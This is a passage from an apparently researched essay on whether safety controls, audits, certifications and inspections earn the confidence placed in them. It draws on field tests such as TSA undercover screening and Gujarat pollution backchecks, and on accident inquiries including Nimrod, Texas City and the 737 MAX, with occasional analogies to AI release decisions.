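A near miss should move this observer from 50% to 89%. If the log records only whether serious harm occurred, a month with a near miss looks the same as a month when nothing went wrong, and the observer ends up at 49%.

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, a well-established tendency that psychologists call outcome bias. The original experiment, by Baron and Hershey in 1988, had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and a preregistered plan. Participants again rated the same medical decision as better when it had ended well.

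People also gain confidence from pure luck. In the experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants predicted coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take a guaranteed 25 cents or bet on getting at least one right for 50 cents. The prize doubled for each additional correct prediction they bet on, up to $8 for all five. Betting on at least three is worth $1.00 on average, the most of any option, and betting on all five is worth only 25 cents.

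In three of the experiments, participants whose early guesses had been lucky later placed riskier bets. A fourth, which asked how willing people were to bet, found a similar pattern, although a simpler yes-or-no measure in the first experiment detected no effect. Each coin toss is independent of earlier ones, so past luck has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and justified none of the added confidence. An AI system's record does contain some information about its future, which makes the error much harder to see outside the laboratory.

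### Whether protection makes people reckless

Risk compensation is the claim that people take more risks when they have more protection. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) describes a strong version in which people keep their risk at a preferred level, so they respond to any gain in safety by taking greater risks. If this version were true, safety controls would achieve very little.

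In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people that a head-mounted camera would track their eyes. The camera, which did not track anything, was attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned pretend money, which they lost if the balloon burst before they banked it.

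Helmet wearers pumped an average of 40.40 times on the balloons that did not burst, against 31.06 for cap wearers, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.14 to 1.04). The helmet offered no protection in a task with cartoon balloons, so Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing it unconsciously brought safety to mind and made people bolder in general.

Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, object that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and spent some time fitting the headgear, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. The original paper also doesn't report where the participants came from. If they were students at the same university, some may have known about its well-publicised helmet research. Radun and Lajunen cannot show that either happened, but keeping the experimenters also unaware of the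 purpose would have ruled out the first.

The balloon game is also a flawed measure of recklessness. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, so stopping at 64 was the most profitable strategy. Both groups were too cautious. If everyone had stopped at their group's average, the helmet wearers would have earned about 18% more than the cap wearers. Even if the helmet changed behaviour, it may have moved people closer to the best strategy.

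Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem in a follow-up with 40 people, *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*. Participants chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a less risky one that paid, for example, either 6 cents or 5. Both were worth 5.5 cents on average, so choosing the riskier gamble did not raise average winnings.

The helmet group did not take more risks overall. But its members picked the riskier gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was, while the control group's choices depended on the alternative. When the alternative was the safest one, the helmet group picked the riskier gamble 49% of the time and the control group 26%. A brain signal that Schmidt and colleagues associate with cognitive control was also weaker in the helmet group, although its strength did not predict how often a person took risks.

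The failure to find a general increase is fairly weak evidence against one. With 20 people in each group, a study has only about a 44% chance of detecting an effect as large as Gamble and Walker's. For someone who thought such an effect as likely as not, a null result should lower the probability to about 37%. (This assumes that the two games are equally sensitive.)

Neither study found that the helmet made people feel safer. Anxiety did not differ between the groups in either study, and Schmidt's helmet wearers rated their sense of security at 8.7 out of 10, against 9.0 for the control group. Even if both results are real, they are not evidence that protection raises confidence. FORRT's replication database entry *Anticipating Divine Protection?* covers a related claim that a hidden cue can make people bolder, in this case that reminders of God increase risk-taking. It lists two attempts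 to repeat that finding, and both failed.

The wider research on helmets offers little support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support it, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from the same laboratory. One was the balloon experiment, and the other measured how closely drivers passed a cyclist with and without a helmet. Neither showed that cyclists ride more dangerously when they wear a helmet.

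The count of 18 to 2 overstates the case against risk compensation. Sixteen of the 23 studies used surveys or crash records, and ten found that helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists, but careful people may be more likely to buy helmets. The relevant comparison is between the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Only three studies made it, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues classed all three as unsupportive of risk compensation.

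Researchers disagree about how to interpret one of those three studies, from Norway. Cyclists who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while cyclists who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down without a helmet does not show that people speed up when they first put one on. They are right about the first ride, but a company that has relied on a filter for two years is more like the habitual wearers, and the Norwegian result suggests that such users behave differently when they have their usual protection.

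Before-and-after evidence from Australia suggests the opposite. When New South Wales made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 and over who wore them rose from 25% to 77% in a year, and compliance with traffic rules rose slightly.

Studies of face masks provide better evidence that some compensation happens. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to compare behaviour before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home (less than 2% of a day) and went to restaurants more. Yan and colleagues could not say whether transmission rose or fell as a result. Governments did not choose the dates at random, so some of the change may have had other causes. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*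 reports that people stood nearer to a partner in a mask, but that compensation was "at best partial".

The evidence supports the claim that people sometimes use up part of a safety gain by taking more risks, but it gives no reason to expect that they will use up all of it. The time people spent at home also doesn't show whether they overrated their masks or knowingly gave up some of the protection to eat with friends.

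### Labels and explanations on AI systems

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about certification labels for AI systems. Labels increased trust and willingness to use the AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but would do less for worries about how well the model performs.

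The scenarios did not involve a real system, so the study cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. To find out, researchers would have to put the same label on an accurate system and an inaccurate one and count how often people follow each. If the label raised reliance equally for both, it would increase confidence without helping people tell them apart. Few experiments of this kind have tested audit seals or published safety documents, and the claim that such seals cause over-reliance rests mostly on analogy.

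Researchers know much more about explanations, because experiments on them usually compare how much people rely on the AI with how accurate it is. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final answers more accurate.

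How much this matters depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by 10 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones in every hundred. If it is right half the time, they accept five more of each, so the explanation increases agreement without improving their decisions overall.

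In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse than the others at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported a result closer to Oskamp's. People judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, so the effect depends on the content of the text.

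Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). People followed wrong advice less when the task was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. By that reasoning, a safety document is more useful when it lets readers check its claims, for example by giving the number of trials and failures, than when it describes at length how thorough the testing was.

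### What organisations believe about their own controls

Surveys provide very little evidence on whether organisations trust their AI controls too much. Many come from companies that sell such controls, and they usually ask managers how confident they are without measuring how well the controls work, so they can't show whether that confidence is justified. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 asked for opinions on the model's abilities rather than on the effectiveness of controls. A useful study would ask each organisation to predict what share of staged attacks its controls would stop, then stage the attacks and compare the results with the prediction. Without independent studies of that kind, nobody can say how common misplaced confidence is among organisations that deploy AI, or how large it tends to be.

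### From laboratory subjects to release committees

None of these experiments studied a board or a release committee. Dillon and Tinsley came closest. Their NASA participants judged near misses much as students did, so working at an organization with risky projects is evidently not enough to prevent the error. In later experiments, though, messages that stressed accountability and the project's importance reduced the error by leading MBA students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically.

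A laboratory subject usually decides alone, in under two hours, with at most a few dollars at stake. A committee can call in an engineer, ask for another test and listen to a colleague who disagrees, all of which could correct a mistaken impression. But its members have probably read the same system card and may all overlook the problems that the card omits, much as separately written programs fail on the same difficult inputs. They may also want the release to go ahead because their careers depend on it, a pressure the helmet wearers in the balloon experiment did not face.

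For these reasons, the sizes of the laboratory effects don't transfer to release committees. Oskamp's 25-point gap comes from 32 people judging one case history, and a committee's gap could be larger or smaller. A developer could measure the effect on its own committee by having each member estimate the probability of a serious problem before and after reading the file. Catastrophes are too rare to check those estimates against, but members could also make before-and-after predictions about more common events, such as how many times outsiders will get past the filters in the first three months. Comparing those predictions with the actual count would show whether reading the file had improved members' accuracy or only increased their confidence.

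## Field tests of inspections and audits

Predictions about a control are useful only if someone later finds out how often the control failed. Field tests have measured this for several kinds of inspection. Government investigators have carried mock weapons through airport checkpoints, and economists have had factory emissions remeasured a few days after the official auditors left.

### Undercover tests at airports

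The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security tests the department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, by sending people through screening with hidden threat items. Roth (2016), then inspector general, told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that his office had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

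The official results are mostly secret. For the 2017 tests, the inspector general's office published only a short summary, DHS OIG (2017). It reports vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but gives no failure rate.

The best-known failure rates come from leaks. ABC News reported in 2015 that TSA screeners had missed the hidden items in 67 of 70 attempts, which the trade publication IFSEC Global gives as 95%. Two years later, Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quoted a source who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When asked whether the figure was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." WFTV's *Why is the TSA failing so many security tests?* reports a failure rate of more than 70% from a different leak.

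If the 2015 leak is accurate, 70 attempts are enough to show that the failure rate was high (95% confidence interval about 88% to 99%). The 2017 figures look better, but outsiders can't tell whether the attempts were equally difficult. At a 95% false pass rate, a passenger's clearance has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95, so it is almost no evidence about whether that passenger is armed. The checkpoint may still be worth having because it may deter people from bringing weapons, an effect that undercover tests can't measure.

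The TSA may not have been badly misled. DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that its four covert tests since 2014 agreed with the agency's internal tests. Fixing the problems has been harder. In 2015, the DHS Secretary summoned senior TSA leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary findings (Roth, 2015). But the congressional watchdog GAO (2019) later warned that the TSA could not ensure efficient progress on the vulnerabilities without changing how it handled them.

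The latest round went worse. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a November 2025 report in which investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. The undercover test produced a key finding, but the department restricted it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, so the people who could have acted on it weren't allowed to read it. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

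### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment on auditing took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court had introduced yearly environmental audits in 1996 for plants with high pollution potential. The rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

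Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and they put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
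- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" would happen but not where.
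- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading in that range makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Plants paid so little for audits that some auditors had probably never taken the measurements.

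The first two rows of this table give the results for all pollutants together. The last two are calculated from them, on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If auditors sometimes did, the true figures in the last two rows are higher.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
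| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a passed reading was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

A pass lowered the chance of a violation from 44% to about 34% under the old system, and from 38% to about 8% under the reformed one. Auditors filled in the same standard report under both.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules, so the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

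The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely moved, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the plant was only slightly over. The average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

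The trial's main limitation is that it introduced all the reforms as a package. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped under the reformed system just when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The trial also lasted only two years, and backcheckers might start colluding with auditors if they had longer to get to know them.

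It is less clear that the old system created misplaced confidence. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most reports only a token review. If anyone was misled, it was probably people further away, such as residents who assumed audited plants were clean, but the researchers didn't survey them.

### What shapes a factory auditor's findings

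Clothing and electronics brands send private auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these visits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when an individual auditor had visited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer.

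The researchers had no backchecks, so they could not say which reports were right. Brands might also send their better-trained teams to factories they already suspect, which would produce some of the same pattern. But an auditor's inexperience does not make a factory safer. If the researchers' statistical adjustments are adequate, many of the shorter lists of violations were short because the auditors missed or left out problems. The payment result, from a different industry and a much larger sample, also fits the findings from Gujarat.

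### Inspecting the financial auditors

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but in the United States a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), re-examines a selection of finished audits each year. Its main measure is the share with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, whether or not the accounts were accurate.

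The rate for the four largest firms rose and then fell sharply. *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters) gives the figures up to 2024, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest.

| Inspection year | Deficient audits, Big Four |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
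| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky, so these rates don't apply to audits in general. Smaller firms do worse. In 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits they examined and 33% of Grant Thornton's. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the figure for audits of brokerage firms at 66%. Regulators elsewhere have seen the opposite trend. In an international survey, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

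The drop from 20% to 8% might mean that audits improved. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that a more lenient regulator is the likelier explanation. It puts the odds that the fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that earlier trends would have lowered the rate only to between 14% and 17%. The dates on the four firms' reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas all four reports had the same date the year before. From this, the essay openly speculates that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings.

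Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* objects that the government appointed the PCAOB's new leaders in 2026, after the 2025 inspections. That is a fair point about the inspections but not about the reports, because the new chair took office in February 2026 and the reports are dated from May to July.

The deficiency rate can't settle this argument, because better audits, softer inspections, or a change in which audits the inspectors picked could each lower it. A second team could re-inspect a random sample without seeing the first team's conclusions, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Until someone does that, the 8% is fairly weak evidence of better auditing.

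### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell by nearly half after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and from July 2010 Ontario's government required hospitals to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist.

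| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario changes were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but the data rule out a reduction close to 50%.

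One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals themselves reported at least 98% compliance, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape considered such figures implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent observers to ten hospitals in Colorado, where hospitals called the checklist standard practice, and found that compliance fell short (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

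Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and saw how such figures can arise. The hospital reported compliance from an electronic form that nurses filled in. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began, because an empty box would come back weeks later as an error for them to correct. Teams rarely held the final debrief, but its boxes were always ticked on the forms that nurses showed the researchers. The study covered one hospital, several years after the Ontario study, so it shows how a compliance rate can become meaningless but not how often that happened in 2010.

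Poor compliance can't be the whole explanation, though. At the hospitals Haynes and colleagues studied, outcomes improved a great deal even though staff completed all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before. Those hospitals also had a local project leader, feedback on their own weaknesses and visits from the researchers. Ontario did not require formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

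The early result may also have overstated the benefit. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, without a comparison group, and staff may take more care when they know researchers are watching. In the study's four high-income hospitals, which were most like Ontario's, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could easily have been due to chance. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

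A randomised trial has since strengthened the case for the checklist. Haugen and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began to use it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses that all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but rated confidence in their results as critically low, using a standard tool for judging such reviews. Most of the underlying studies were also observational, which leaves room for bias. The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, but Ontario's 98% was poor evidence that teams were doing so.

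### Workplace inspections that reduced injuries

The best evidence that ordinary government inspections prevent harm comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that weren't chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

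The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims, which are insurance claims for injuries at work, so they did not depend on the inspectors' own judgment. An employer could still have responded to the inspection by discouraging workers from claiming. But costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, and discouraging claims would probably have had the opposite effect, because it would have suppressed minor claims most.

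The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Inspections had nearly the same effect in the two separate programmes, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect is useful but modest. Roughly nine in ten injuries still happen, so an inspected workplace is still far from safe. If employers expanded dangerous work by more than about 10% because of a clean inspection, total injuries would end up higher than before.

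### Features of the inspections that worked

These cases differ in several ways that could explain why some inspections reduced harm and others did not.

| | Who chose the inspector | How anyone could tell if a pass was wrong | What a bad finding led to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | No routine check | Often nothing, because the regulator distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random assignment | Backchecks of 20% of readings | Severe penalties for the worst polluters |
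| California workplaces | The state | Injury claims | Legal orders and fines |
| Ontario checklists | The hospital, which reported on itself | No routine check | At one hospital, a query to the nurse about the form |
| Airport screening | The government | Undercover tests | Sometimes a quick response, sometimes none |

In both cases with good evidence of reduced harm, the organisation under inspection could not choose or dismiss the inspector. This independence seems to matter more than professional rules. Gujarat's old system already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification, but its auditors still passed about two thirds of the violations. The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer selects and pays its own auditor, or when an employer commissions a bias audit of its hiring software.

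Independence isn't enough, as the airport results show. The government employs or hires the screeners, and passengers don't choose who searches them, yet the screeners apparently missed most of the hidden items. Their problem was detection rather than honesty, and undercover tests revealed it because the testers knew where the weapons were. Unannounced tests can also reveal what an AI system's filters miss. Backchecks are most useful where inspectors have a reason to lie. California's inspectors had little reason to, which may be why inspections there reduced injuries without an equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks.

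Penalties also matter, and they seem to influence where improvement happens. In Gujarat, pollution fell at plants that faced closure but hardly changed at those that could expect a warning letter. Forms were always complete at the hospital that Facey and colleagues studied, where nurses were penalized for incomplete ones.

These comparisons cover a few very different settings, any of which could have succeeded or failed for other reasons. Only the Gujarat researchers tested such features in a randomised trial, and they tested them together. Their results are good evidence for the full set of features, but an organisation that copied only the cheapest part might see no benefit.

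## Accidents at organisations whose safety paperwork was in order

Field tests can count what an inspection misses, but they rarely show how people relied on the result. Accident inquiries often do, because investigators obtain internal documents and question staff. They can find out who signed a safety document, whether that person had read it, and what people did because of it. A different kind of reassurance failed in each of the four accidents below.

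### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air, in a bay that had no fire suppression system.

The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which concluded that the aircraft was safe. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, figures that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes from the official inquiry. Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations handled the work:

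- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, assessed the hazards. It left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately kept quiet about how much was unfinished.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. It signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.
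- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team didn't read the reports carefully either. It then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ signed the safety case without having read the reports, and would presumably have signed whatever they contained. Its signature therefore made the safety case look independently checked but was almost no evidence of whether the case was sound.

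Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 years without a fire of this kind gives only a 75% chance of another ten without one. The manufacturers had also changed the aircraft. They fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. By 2004 the final design had flown for only about 15 years, which lowers that chance to 60%. Engineers who knew the aircraft well could have justified a higher figure, but they also knew about fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

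So the confidence came before the safety case, which mostly confirmed it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. It can't have reassured many of the crews, but it did reassure the ministry's team and QinetiQ, who had the power to demand more work.

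*The Nimrod Review* concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", and recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases". The new name was meant to make writers look for dangers instead of assuming safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects the inquiry's findings with Nancy Leveson's argument that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people writing them look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold. People writing safety cases for AI face the same temptation.

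### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

Before the explosion, fewer of BP's refinery workers were getting hurt in everyday accidents such as falls, and BP treated this as a sign that it also had process safety under control. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions in equipment that holds dangerous materials. After the explosion, BP formed and funded an independent panel, as the US Chemical Safety Board had urged. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it, and Leveson was one of its 11 members. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) accepted that personal injury rates had improved significantly, but found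 that BP had been wrong to infer anything about process safety from them, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but preventing explosions takes reliable gauges, alarms and relief valves. A company that works hard to prevent cuts and falls but neglects this equipment will still see its injury rate fall. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated a drop in rude answers as evidence that its model won't help anyone build a weapon.

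Counting explosions instead of injuries would not have worked for BP, because even a dangerous refinery will usually go ten years without an explosion. Injuries are frequent enough to show a meaningful trend, which is probably one reason managers like to track them. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called on BP to use new indicators. Small leaks, failed alarms and overdue equipment inspections are common enough to count and much closer to the causes of an explosion than injuries are.

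### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory three weeks before the fire. The certificate was for SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

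Several organisations were involved in the factory's SA8000 certification. Social Accountability International is responsible for the standard, and a sister agency accredits the companies that certify factories. One of those companies, RINA, used a subcontractor for the audit. The German retailer KiK, which bought the factory's clothes, says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. KiK also mentions the SA8000 certificate and says that it placed its orders in good faith. After the fire, the factory owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defence, according to an article preserved by News Sniffer, although survivors had described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

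RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed afterwards. Aleem Ahmed, a worker, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true, since the auditor would have seen the extinguishers and recorded them. Barred windows are much harder to disguise for a day, so if the bars were already there during the audit, the auditor either missed them or accepted them.

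As with repeated attempts at a test, a clean fourth audit at KiK is good evidence of safety if the managers had repaired each fault that the earlier audits found, but weak evidence if they had learned what to tidy up before a visit.

The evidence about this certificate is less reliable than in the other three cases, because most of it comes from a certifier, a buyer and a campaign group, all of which have a stake in the answer. In 2020 a court in Karachi found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. No safety audit could have predicted arson, but locked exits trap people however a fire starts. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* cites a computer simulation in which the building's safety faults kept workers from escaping in time.

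### The 737 MAX after its redesign

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending a certificate that dated back to the original 737 of 1967. Airlines, pilots and passengers relied on that approval. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

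Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. A single faulty sensor could also trigger MCAS repeatedly. Key FAA certification engineers had assessed a milder version of the system than the one airlines received. They later told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the redesign, although the FAA's flight-test staff had.

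The main congressional inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that oversight of MCAS was fragmented and that Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft had approved the software without fully understanding it. Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' manuals and assumed they would cope if it malfunctioned, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's broader explanations, including pressure to compete with Airbus, a culture of concealment, and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

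Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and some of its language is partisan or at least heated. The evidence is stronger than the language might suggest, because the staff had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

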